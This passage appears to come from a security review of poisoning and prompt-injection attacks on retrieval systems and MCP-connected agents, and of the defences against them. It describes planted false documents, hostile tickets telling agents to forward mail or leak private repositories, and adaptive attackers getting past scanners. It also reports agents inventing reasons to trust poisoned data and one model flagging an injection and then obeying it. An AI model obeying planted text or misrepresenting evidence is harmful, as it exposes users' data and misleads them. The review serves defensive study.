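| P³A, the researchers' new attack | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The instruction addressed to the model was a more effective attack than the false passage until a reranker was added, and then the instruction almost stopped working. The reranker placed it near the bottom because a command is a poor answer to a factual question. The false passage did answer the question, and the reranker could not detect that the answer was wrong.

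The researchers trained this reranker on 1,000 harmless examples from the same subject area and attached the question to every candidate so that a document gained no advantage by copying it. Many rerankers are less well prepared, and an operator who installs one without these steps may get less protection.

P³A writes a confident passage that states the false answer, then changes about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score. The second step requires a copy of the reranker, but the attack reached a 63.0% success rate without that step. One planted document was enough for the attack to succeed on 58.6% of the questions in Natural Questions and 31.6% of those in another set, drawn from web searches.

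A filter that detects commands would have the same weakness as the reranker, but to a greater degree. It might catch a ticket that contains an instruction to forward mail, but it would miss the competitor's ticket about lost invoices, which contains no command. Filters that detect odd writing don't help either. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted recommendations read slightly more smoothly than real Reddit comments, so such a filter would remove the real comments first.

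### Whether the model adopts the text

Thornton tested the last step alone by giving poisoned documents directly to five models, in 15 scenarios each. Llama 4 reproduced the harmful advice in 14 scenarios (93.3%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 in nine, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in eight each, and GPT-5.3 in seven (46.7%). Llama 4 clearly did worst, but the other four differed by at most two scenarios.

Their ranking also depends on the scoring method. The figures above come from matching answers against the planted text. When another model checked whether the answers were actually unsafe, it flagged one of Claude's 15 and 13 of GPT-4o's. Thornton suggests that Claude often acknowledged the documents without passing on usable instructions. Newer models have since replaced most of the five.

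Safety training gives a model much less protection against a false number in a table than against advice on bypassing a login. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and wrote misleading descriptions for them. They put the files on four data-sharing sites, in private storage that only their own agents could search. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers asked the agents to investigate each subject, but did not mention any dataset in their requests.

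The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84.2% of 450 runs. Its false findings entered the final work without a warning in 49.6% of all runs, or 59% of the runs with a download. Agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to honest error. Some invented reasons to trust the data, such as a claim that the study had been registered in advance. Others criticised the genuine dataset because the planted description contained criticism of it.

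The wording of the request made a large difference. A one-sentence request led to a poisoned conclusion in 61.3% of runs, but a longer one that asked for critical analysis did so in only 26.7%. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of this apparent resistance to agents that never retrieved the data. Dividing each rate by its retrieval rate gives a more mixed picture:

| Request | Downloaded the poisoned data | Poisoned conclusion, if downloaded | Poisoned conclusion overall |
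|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 90.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Critical analysis | 76.7% | 34.8% | 26.7% |

If only the download rate had changed, the rate of poisoned conclusions would have fallen to about 52%. Fewer downloads therefore explain about 9 points of the 35-point drop. The rest of the drop occurred after agents downloaded the data, often because they judged it unsuitable for the kind of analysis requested. Suspicion explains hardly any of this, since agents given the critical request flagged a problem in only 6% of runs. An attacker who tailored the dataset to that kind of analysis might reverse much of the drop.

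### Who can write to the collection

The first factor, P(W), depends on who can add text, and here collections differ far more than models do.

| Collection | Who can write | What the attacker has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open, such as the web or a public dataset site | Anyone | Moderators, where there are any |
| Shared, such as support tickets or a company wiki | Anyone with an account | A login that ties the text to an account, and sometimes a review |
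| Curated, such as published help articles | A few named staff | Staff accounts, or an editor's judgement |

*ShieldRAG* considers open or weakly governed sources the realistic route for an attack, and Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers often can't write to private or curated collections. Even in open collections, moderators may delete a planted comment before a search engine indexes it, though that study did not measure how often this happens. But one editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of false articles on Russian history that survived for over a decade. After a draft of the study appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements said they were already seeing attempts to influence AI answers, and tightened their rules.

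The support company's server searches curated help articles and shared tickets, and it also reaches the open web if it fetches linked pages. One search can return articles and tickets side by side. Curated articles can still contain false claims that staff copied from tickets, and those claims are much more credible in a help article than in a ticket.

### Controlling what gets in

Write controls act on the first factor, so they work against both false claims and malicious instructions, however well the text ranks. The company could index a ticket only after an employee has closed it and confirmed the solution. Reviewers will miss some hostile tickets, and an attacker can submit more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a reviewer lets through one hostile ticket in twenty and half of those end up in an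 answer, so that p is 2.5%. Twenty tickets would then give the attacker a 40% chance of at least one success, if the odds stayed the same for each. In practice, a reviewer who has caught one false ticket will check the next more carefully, if someone links both to the same account.

The bluntest control is to exclude user-written text. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written sites in Co-STORM, which removed about two of the 12.5 pages it used per question. The reports' average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers suspect that their scoring missed the loss of first-hand experience. That loss would matter to the support company, because old tickets often contain the only account of a rare fault. The company could keep tickets in a separate search tool for agents to use when the help articles have no answer.

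### Recording where a document came from

If tickets stay in the main search, the server can at least label each chunk with its author's role, its date and whether staff have checked it. A model can then give an unconfirmed ticket less weight than a published guide. The label doesn't establish that the text is true, and the company can't make someone else's agent use it.

Agents do use such information when instructed to. Gyevnár and colleagues told their agents to check, for every dataset, whether credible papers cite it, whether other people use it, whether its numbers look odd, whether it agrees with related datasets, and whether somebody might have manipulated it. In 150 runs with these checks, no poisoned finding reached the final work without a warning, and agents flagged the data in 77.3% of runs. When agents were told only to act as rigorous scientists, 16.7% of runs were fully poisoned.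 Agents running the checks also rejected genuine data in three cases because its numbers really were odd.

Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest sign of poisoning, followed by unusual numbers. The popularity check is weaker because three of the four sites count an owner's own downloads. The researchers made their datasets before they wrote the checks, so the datasets were not designed to evade them. An attacker who knew about the checks could plant several datasets that agreed with one another.

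Good records also help after an attack. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method that logs the exact passages behind each answer. When someone reports a bad answer, the software hides suspicious phrases one at a time and asks the model again to find which phrase caused the error. The company can then remove one false sentence and keep the rest of a useful passage. In tests on five families of attack and six models, the method gave the best balance between finding false text and not wrongly flagging legitimate text.

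An MCP operator can log which chunks it sent, but the answer appears in someone else's application, and the operator can't rerun that application's model. It has to rely on users to report errors, and they have little reason to report an answer that repeats a plausible lie.

However, the operator can monitor the search results. Thornton proposes comparing how often a document appears for sensitive queries and for ordinary ones, because a planted document should appear almost only for the queries it targets. With the alarm set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, the method caught two-thirds of the planted documents among Wikipedia articles but only one in six in the security collection, where legitimate documents also discuss attacks.

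### Checking sources against each other

Cross-checking compares the passages a search returns and treats any that differs from the rest as suspect. Yang and colleagues tried two such methods, RobustRAG and TrustRAG. RobustRAG gets an answer from each passage separately and combines the answers, while TrustRAG groups similar passages and tries to resolve conflicts.

| Planted text | No cross-checking | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
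|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible false passage | 27.6% | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| P³A | 72.2% | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Time for 100 questions | 3.4 minutes | 25.3 minutes | 16.8 minutes |

Both methods rely on most of the passages being honest. In this test the attacker planted five documents, and Yang and colleagues' figures imply that about four of the five passages the model read were the attacker's. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes poisoned passages that differ from one another, so defences that group or compare passages have less of a pattern to detect. Nie and colleagues found that TrustRAG also had limited effect against CRCP, lowering the attack's success rate with GPT-4o from 92.2% to 69.0%.

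Several passages therefore count as independent evidence only if different people wrote them. The support company knows which account filed each ticket, so its server could return at most one ticket per account in any search. A competitor would then need several accounts to fill the results, and would have to pay for each one if the company indexed tickets only from paying customers. For many faults, though, the collection has only one relevant document and nothing to check it against.

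## What frameworks, models and gateways do with returned text

After a search returns a hostile ticket, the harm depends mostly on software that the support company doesn't run. A customer's agent might search for "invoice export error" and get back five chunks, one of which tells it to copy the user's recent emails into a new support request.

The company's server sends the chunk. If the customer's employer runs a gateway (a program that relays all traffic between its agents and MCP servers), the chunk goes there next. The MCP client unpacks the reply, and an agent framework (a library such as LangChain that handles the loop of model calls and tool calls) turns it into a message. The host adds the message to the model's context. The model may then save a note for later sessions or propose another tool call, which goes back through the same software.

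| Point | Who controls it | What a check there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Server, before it replies | The support company | Strip hidden characters, add the author and date |
| Gateway, on the way in | The customer's employer | Scan the text for signs of an attack |
| Client and framework | The agent's developer | Scan the text, or label it as untrusted |
| Model | The model's developer | Decline to follow the instruction |
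| Next tool call | The host or the gateway | Block the call, or ask the user |
| Note saved to memory | The agent's developer | Record where the note came from |

### Frameworks pass the text on unchanged

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested whether frameworks check anything. They ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 11 frameworks and directly through OpenAI's API. Each agent was connected to an honest server and a malicious one, and could read a file containing a planted secret. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests, usually by getting the agent to make a tool call the attacker wanted. The secret reached the researchers' collection server in 255 of about 9,200 scored tests (2.8%). That figure is a minimum because many calls went to dummy tools that recorded the request but sent nothing.

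None of the 12 set-ups deliberately defended against hostile text, and in nine of them attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI (16.6%) because it rejects two tools with the same name, and lowest for AG2 (4.6%) because it rarely completed the outgoing call. The choice of model mattered far more, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

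These rates are for a malicious server, which can put instructions in its tool descriptions, input schemas or responses. An honest server that returns a hostile ticket passes on instructions only in its response. Of the 45 attacks, 26 used the description, and the paper's results by attack type don't include a separate rate for responses, so the study doesn't establish which of the three is most effective for an attacker. Its finding about frameworks still applies to honest servers, because frameworks also add tool responses to the conversation without checking them.

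Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that it tells developers in its documentation to treat MCP servers as trusted. Microsoft's answer is reasonable for attacks by a malicious server, but it doesn't help with the support company's server, which is trustworthy but returns text written by customers who may not be.

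### Attacks the model can and can't see

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, kept the agent software fixed and changed only the model, so that differences in the results would come from the model. They describe what the model sees at step t as

c_t = (h, p, S_t, R_≤t)

where h is the fixed system instruction, p the user's task, S_t the available tool schemas and R_≤t every tool response so far. A hostile ticket becomes part of R and stays there, so it can influence every later decision in the task. An attack that changes none of the four parts is invisible to the model and can succeed whichever model the agent uses.

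The study tested 25 types of attack on nine models, in 3,375 trials, and grouped the attacks by the layer where they enter. The average success rate was 58.3% for attacks through the user's task or the files the agent reads, 67.7% through the client, 62.5% through servers and tools, and 71.4% through the network connection. The network figure covers only three types of attack, one of which redirects the connection and succeeded every time on every model.

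Most of the 25 types need a malicious server, a faulty program or control of the network. Two resemble the hostile ticket. One hides instructions in a file the agent reads, and the other puts them in a crafted tool response, which an honest server could also relay.

| Model | Instructions in a file | Crafted tool response | All 25 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 20% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 20% | 45.1% |
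| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.3% | 60% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3% | 20% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 46.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 86.7% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 93.3% | 100% | 74.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 81.6% |

The overall score is a poor guide to how a model handles returned text. GPT-4.1 has one of the worst totals but resisted every hostile file, while the newer GPT-5.5 followed the instructions in all of them. Each figure in the two middle columns comes from five scenarios, each run three times with the model's randomness set to the minimum. Another language model judged whether these attacks had worked, and a second judge agreed with it in 84.2% of cases. These limits make the table weak evidence for the models' exact order, though it is still good evidence that they differ.

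### What current models resist

Developers publish system cards, which report safety tests on each new model. Recent ones include a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public prompt-injection contests. The benchmark replays about 1,800 of the contestants' attacks against agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer screen. The figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026.

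| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. The results in the two cards come from slightly different sets of attacks. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic ran its tests without its defences against prompt injection. Attacks also tend to work best on the models contestants aimed them at, which favours models released later.

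In the tool-calling scenarios, which most resemble a retrieval server, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. That is far better than the COPEX results for older models. Fable 5.1 is now also out of date, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A fixed set of attacks can overstate a model's security because real attackers change what doesn't work. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario on the newer models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. A stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, while the fixed coding attacks had succeeded 0.3% of the time even with 15 attempts.

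Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact task and may be caught if they keep trying. Both points are fair, but anyone can subscribe to the same model and practice attacks in private, and an attacker who writes a ticket about invoice exports can guess the task fairly well.

The stronger attacker succeeded only when another safeguard had switched the request to a different model. When Anthropic's filter against hacking flags a request, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in this test and never followed the attacker's instructions. So the model that reads a hostile ticket may not be the one the user chose, and may be easier to fool.

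A model can also recognise an attack and carry it out anyway. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures in the cross-framework study, it labelled the text a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted.

### One attempt and many attempts

The earlier formula for the probability of at least one success in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes that the attempts are independent. Figures from a Gray Swan test of an older model, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how far the formula can be trusted.

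| Attempts | Predicted from 4.7% per attempt | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but much too high at a hundred. Some scenarios are probably easy to break and others very hard, so more attempts add little once the easy ones are broken. Still, 63% is over 13 times the single-attempt rate of 4.7%, and someone who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate the risk.

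An attack's success also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer screen, 17.8% of single attempts worked, and 78.6% of attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

Every agent whose search returns a planted ticket gives the attacker another attempt. Suppose 1,000 agents read the ticket and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, which was Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt on the benchmark. If the agents were independent, the chance that at least one obeys would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But they wouldn't be independent. If many of them use the same model, they will probably respond alike, so a ticket could fool many of them or almost none.

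### Scanning the text before the model reads it

A gateway or host can scan each tool result and withhold anything suspicious. Anthropic's scanners, which it calls probes, inspect results before the model acts on them. The Shade tests show how much protection the probes added for Fable 5.1.

| Attacker | Probes | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
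| Original Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The probes stopped about 78% of each attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But they protected only two more scenarios against the stronger attacker, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed. The probes also make an attack slower and easier to notice, which helps if somebody is monitoring. Their value varies by model. With Claude Sonnet 5's extended reasoning turned off, they reduced the stronger attacker's success rate only from 40.3% to 37.5%.

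Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, adds a second check that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attack attempts each, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards and none did in auto mode. Red-teamers had written those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to auto mode, so the result is weaker evidence than a test with adapted attacks would provide.

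Birhan and colleagues tested scanning in an MCP set-up. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the user's task, each tool's schema and each tool response, and answered only "allow" or "block". The agent received an error message in place of any blocked response. Averaged over four models and eight types of attack, the attack success rate was 80.6% without scanning. It fell to 50.6% when the scanner read only the user's task, 53.8% when it read only schemas and responses, and 41.2% when it read all three.

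The 41.2% is weak evidence about hostile tickets, because the eight types did not include the two that carry instructions in returned text. Scanning the user's task would not help against hostile tickets either, since the user's question is innocent. The whole gain from scanning schemas and responses came from three types of attack, and the test had only five runs per model for each type. The scanner also read only a limited length of text, so an attacker might get past it by putting the instruction near the end of a long document. It checked a response only after the tool had run, too late to prevent any harm done by the tool itself.

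None of these tests measured false alarms, since every trial was an attack. Shaikh and Montaruli measured them for a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of the nine merely named another tool from the same server, as in "Use read_text_file instead".

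That false-alarm rate would be too high for search results. If the scanner had the same accuracy on the support company's chunks and 10 in every 10,000 returned chunks were hostile, it would flag about 4 hostile chunks and 719 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 160 would be real. A language model would probably be more accurate than a list of patterns, but harmless chunks would still far outnumber hostile ones.

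### Why the server can't settle what is an instruction

The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but a server can't remove every instruction, because a support company's most useful text consists of instructions. A help article might correctly tell users to "delete the old export profile and run the import again", and an attacker could put the same sentence in a ticket to cause damage.

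Whether the agent should act on a sentence in returned text depends on what the user asked for and who wrote the sentence. The server doesn't have the user's request, because it receives only a query such as "invoice export error" while the host keeps the conversation. If the user asked how to fix the export, the agent should report the advice to delete the profile. If the user asked it to apply the fix, deleting the profile may be right. If the user asked how many customers have the problem, the agent shouldn't delete anything. The server would return the same chunk in all three cases.

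Shaikh and Montaruli propose that MCP add a field that marks a text as prose or an instruction. This might work for the server's own tool descriptions, but the support company would have to guess how to label customers' tickets.

Sanitising can still remove text that no honest document needs, such as invisible characters. But in the cross-framework study, instructions hidden in such characters never worked in 209 tests, while instructions in plain language worked much better. Removing the characters would therefore not have prevented any of the successful attacks. Labels showing who wrote a chunk and whether staff reviewed it are more useful, because software further along can apply rules based on them.

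### Blocking flows whatever the text says

Information-flow control is a defence that labels data or tools by source and sensitivity and forbids certain movements between them, however persuasive the text is. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that applies this control to MCP.

An administrator or tool developer gives each tool two labels, each set to high or low. One marks whether the tool reads confidential data, and the other marks whether it writes to a confidential place. Further labels can limit a tool's access to the network or files. The host connects only to the gateway, which passes calls on to the real servers and records the confidentiality level of the data the session has accessed.

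Ntousakis works through the GitHub attack, in which a public issue told an agent to publish its user's private projects:

1. The user asks the agent to deal with the issues on a public project.
2. The agent calls `list_issues`. The gateway marks the session as low, because the data is public.
3. The model reads the hostile issue and follows it.
4. The agent tries to read a private repository, which has the label high.
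5. The gateway refuses, because a session that has read public text may not read private data.

By step 3 the attack has completely fooled the model, but the private data still never enters its context. SAMOS prevents a single session from combining two parts of the lethal trifecta, untrusted content and private data.

The same rule also blocks legitimate work. A developer who asks an agent to fix a public bug using code from a private repository would get the same refusal at step 5. A looser rule could allow the private read and then forbid any public write. This would also stop the theft, but the agent could not publish the fix. Ntousakis suggests that future versions could use separate sessions for public and private material.

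GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private files, so neither label fits. Its developers would have to split it in two or make it report how confidential each file is. The support company's `search` tool has the same problem, since one call can return a public article, a paid guide and a ticket. Separate tools for articles and tickets would make it much easier for a customer's gateway to apply such rules.

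Two confidentiality levels are also too few for some jobs. In the Supabase attack, an agent copied secret tokens into a ticket that the attacker could read. An administrator could have kept the tokens out of the reply by labeling the reply tool as low and forbidding any flow from high to low. But tickets are confidential too, so the agent could not have answered any ticket it had read.

The earlier systems CaMeL and FIDES label individual pieces of data, which allows finer rules but requires a correct label on every piece. SAMOS needs only a few labels per tool, but people must write them by hand. The evidence for SAMOS is a single case study. Ntousakis writes that SAMOS preserves the server's original functions, but gives no measurements of blocked attacks, false alarms or lost usefulness.

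### Text the agent saves for later

Some agents keep notes between sessions, so text from a hostile document can enter those notes and cause harm weeks later. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measures this risk and the downsides of enforcing labels on the notes. The tests simulated an office assistant that, over 60 sessions, read documents about invented companies, saved what seemed useful, and later paid invoices and sent reports. They exposed each model to 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. An attack succeeded if the agent later acted on the planted value or instruction.

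Motwani compared three arrangements. In the first, notes had no labels. In the second, the model could see whether each note came from the user or from an outside document, but nothing stopped it from using either. In the third, the surrounding software enforced the labels, so an outside note couldn't trigger a payment or a data transfer until a simulated user confirmed it. The simulated user wrongly approved a planted value one time in ten.

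| Model | Attack success, no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Honest requests done without asking, no labels | Labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
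| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% |

Without labels, most of the difference between models arose when they decided what to save. Llama saved every planted document. The other five models saved something from 34 of 290 documents that were bluntly worded, with phrases such as "Ignore the earlier setting", but from 132 of 250 that just stated a false fact. A keyword filter on what the agent saved made no difference. These results fit those on false documents in search, where a plausible false statement got past a reranker that caught commands.

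Showing the labels was nearly enough for four models but not for Terra or Llama. Motwani considers enforcement necessary because an operator can't know in advance how a customer's model will behave, and the next update may change that behavior.

Even with no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user. The share fell to 86% for every model because honest suppliers also send their bank details by email, and the agent needed one exchange with the user about each such fact before acting on it. There were 15 of these facts across 105 requests, so 14% of requests required an exchange. Afterward, the software treated the fact as the user's own and did not ask again. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of new outside facts rather than the number of requests. An agent that acts on a different document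 every time would have to ask every time.

The cautious models themselves asked the user. Llama never did, so the software showed about ten confirmation prompts per 100 requests. Every attack that still succeeded on Llama went through one of these prompts. The attack success rate was zero when the user never approved a planted value and 15.3% when the user approved half of them. Real users tire of approving prompts, so they may be closer to the user who approved half.

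Labels without enforcement were often more annoying than the full defence. The software regularly merged notes on the same subject and gave each merged note the lowest trust level of its parts. If the user had confirmed a supplier's account, the next merge could mark it as untrusted again, and a careful model would prompt the user to confirm it again. Motwani cites two other studies in which crude labels did worse. Cerruti and colleagues found that filtering notes by source reduced legitimate actions from 93% to 53%, and Zhan and colleagues found that giving merged notes the least trusted label cut task success to about 5%.

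Motwani's planted texts were simple templates that didn't adapt to the defence, so the attack success rates without enforcement are minimums. The enforced rules don't depend on wording, which should make them harder to evade, but an attacker could still write a convincing lie for the user to confirm. The simulated user always knew the right answer, whereas a real user might look for the supplier's account number in the same hostile email.

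Labels also let agents clean up afterwards. When Motwani withdrew every hostile document at the end of a run, agents with labels kept none of the planted items they had saved, while agents without labels kept between 67% and 93% because their notes didn't record a source. The support company's search results already include identifiers, so an agent that stored them could delete everything it had learned from a ticket that staff later found to be hostile, provided the company had a way to notify the agent.

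## How published threat models classify these attacks

An operator can use a published list of threats to find gaps in its own threat model. Six documents published between December 2025 and June 2026 are meant to cover MCP as a whole. They list many of the same dangers, but the support company's hostile ticket would fall under different headings in them. None has a heading for a customer who copies the knowledge base one permitted search at a time.

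### What the six documents cover

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list, with 57 threats across five parts of an MCP system. The journal version, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), separates the host from the client, making six parts. Each threat has a category from a Microsoft scheme called STRIDE and a score from another called DREAD.

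In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) sorted 38 threats into five groups by the kind of remedy each needs. To find the threats, they started from the specification and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each layer. They then compared the results with existing security lists and dropped any threat that nobody had carried out in a laboratory or in real use.

Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, distinguish security, where someone gains access or changes something without permission, from safety, where the system follows valid instructions and still does harm. They argue that MCP blurs the two. In their example, an attacker puts a document into a company's knowledge base that leads the model to mistakenly treat deleting a database as permitted.

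The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, IBM and Anthropic. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) groups threats into twelve categories, from identity to logging, and also sorts them by how specific they are to MCP. Seven are specific to the protocol, eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, and 19 are conventional.

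The last two documents are shorter. The NSA's guidance of May 2026 describes weaknesses in real deployments and recommends ways to reduce them. Syed's Internet-Draft of June 2026, which expired on 3 December, describes six classes of flaw and proposes rules for preventing them. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Syed is probably the Syed Anas Mohiuddin who reported SSRF flaws to five organisations, which would explain why the draft covers SSRF in the most detail.

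Several of these documents are closer to checklists than to full threat models because they don't list the protected assets or trusted components. Some entries in the table are therefore inferred from the threats these documents describe.

| Document | Assets | Attackers | What it trusts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Data, credentials and service across the whole system | Mainly someone who runs or takes over a server, but also eavesdroppers and outside callers | Nothing that crosses a boundary unchecked | In its tests, server flaws, model training and network settings |
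| Shen and colleagues | The agent's decisions, credentials, user data | Anyone who can write text the model reads, malicious servers, outside callers | No list of trusted parts | Threats that nobody has demonstrated |
| Gaire and colleagues | Integrity, confidentiality and availability | Malicious developers, supply-chain attackers, insiders, possibly states | The host, which enforces policy | General attacks on models, such as poisoned weights |
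| Coalition for Secure AI | Credentials, data, code and computing budgets | Outsiders, malicious servers, other tenants, hostile administrators | Depends on where the server runs and who wrote it | Misinformation unrelated to security, model alignment, legal compliance |
| NSA | Sensitive records, access tokens, availability | Malicious actors inside or outside the network | No tool or model output, even from vetted components | Any ranking of the threats |
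| Syed | Cloud credentials, internal services, files | Anyone who can influence the text a model reads | No arguments in a tool call | Separation of tenants, rate limits, false documents |

Much of the longer lists is about malicious servers, and this affects the advice. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends choosing servers hosted by the service provider, such as GitHub's. This helps against impostors, but the Asana incident involved Asana's own server, and the agent that published its user's private projects was using GitHub's official one.

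### STRIDE applied to `search` and `fetch`

STRIDE takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat. An external client that calls the support company's server could cause five of them through `search` and `fetch`:

- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone else. The caller uses a token stolen from another customer.
- **Tampering** is changing data without permission. Both tools only read, so a caller can't do this through them.
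- **Repudiation** is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. If the logs record only the server's own credential, the company can't show which customer fetched a document.
- **Information disclosure** is revealing data to someone who shouldn't have it. `fetch` returns a staff note, or an error message reveals that the note exists.
- **Denial of service** is making a system unavailable. One script uses up a call limit that all customers share.
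- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining rights that the system should have withheld. A customer on the free plan gets the authorization server to grant `staff:read`.

This exercise is useful because each item suggests a fix, such as logging the customer's identity or giving each account its own limit. But it misses slow copying, such as when a paying customer's script collects every guide the customer may read. Each reply is authorised, and the harm comes only from the total. ToolSiphon copied most of what the attacker was permitted to read, although every permission check worked.

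The published lists have the same gap. Huang and colleagues include data exfiltration but define it as extraction without authorization, which excludes copying by authorized callers. Shen and colleagues list callers who study a server's tool list, which covers the preparation for copying but not the copying itself. The Coalition for Secure AI treats missing rate limits as a problem of availability and cost, including "denial of wallet", where an attacker runs up the victim's bills. An operator who set a limit for those reasons would probably choose a per-minute cap, which would barely slow an attacker who copies the data gradually.

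STRIDE suits returned content less well, because a single hostile ticket can fall under all six categories. The attacker spoofs support staff by writing the ticket as if it came from them, and arguably tampers with the collection by filing it. If a user's agent obeys the ticket and forwards private mail, that is information disclosure. In the Supabase demonstration, the attacker also gained the use of the agent's authority, which is elevation of privilege. A ticket that sent agents into endless searches would cause denial of service. Repudiation applies too, because the server's log shows only an ordinary call with a valid token, not whether the user or the ticket prompted it.

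These attacks all happen because the model treats untrusted text as an instruction. STRIDE has no category for this cause because it classifies attacks by what happens to the system, so an analyst could record them as six separate problems.

The lists also disagree about labels. Huang and colleagues classify prompt injection as tampering. Shen and colleagues classify indirect prompt injection as information disclosure but "resource content poisoning" as tampering, although both entries describe instructions in outside material that a tool returns. The two entries belong to groups with different remedies: checking and cleaning the server's tool descriptions and other metadata for content poisoning, and isolating retrieved text inside the host for indirect injection. The support company's tool descriptions are not malicious, so only isolation would help with a hostile ticket. Similarly, the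 text of *MCP-38* groups SSRF with identity and supply-chain threats, while its table of definitions groups it with prompt injection.

Shen and colleagues argue that existing frameworks are too coarse because no single entry in them adequately describes the GitHub attack. But their own list needs at least three entries to describe it: indirect injection, a chain of harmless tools, and data exfiltration. Using several entries is reasonable for an attack with several steps, but it weakens their criticism of the other frameworks. They also write that attackers contributed malicious files to public repositories, and call the threat "confirmed in production". They may be referring to the attack that Invariant Labs published, but researchers carried out that attack using an issue in their own test account.

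The number of threats in a STRIDE category is a poor guide to the category's importance. The journal version labels 22 of the 57 threats as tampering, 16 as information disclosure, seven as denial of service, six as spoofing, five as elevation of privilege and only one, poor auditing, as repudiation. The NSA gives audit logs much more weight, because investigators can't reconstruct an incident without them.

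### A false document that nobody altered

If the competitor's ticket contains no instruction, only the false claim that failed invoice exports have no fix, the nearest category is tampering, because the collection now contains a falsehood. The fit is imperfect because the competitor was entitled to file a ticket and nobody changed an existing record. The search correctly found the ticket relevant, and the permission check correctly allowed the reader to see it. The damage happens afterwards, when a model treats the claim as credible and repeats it.

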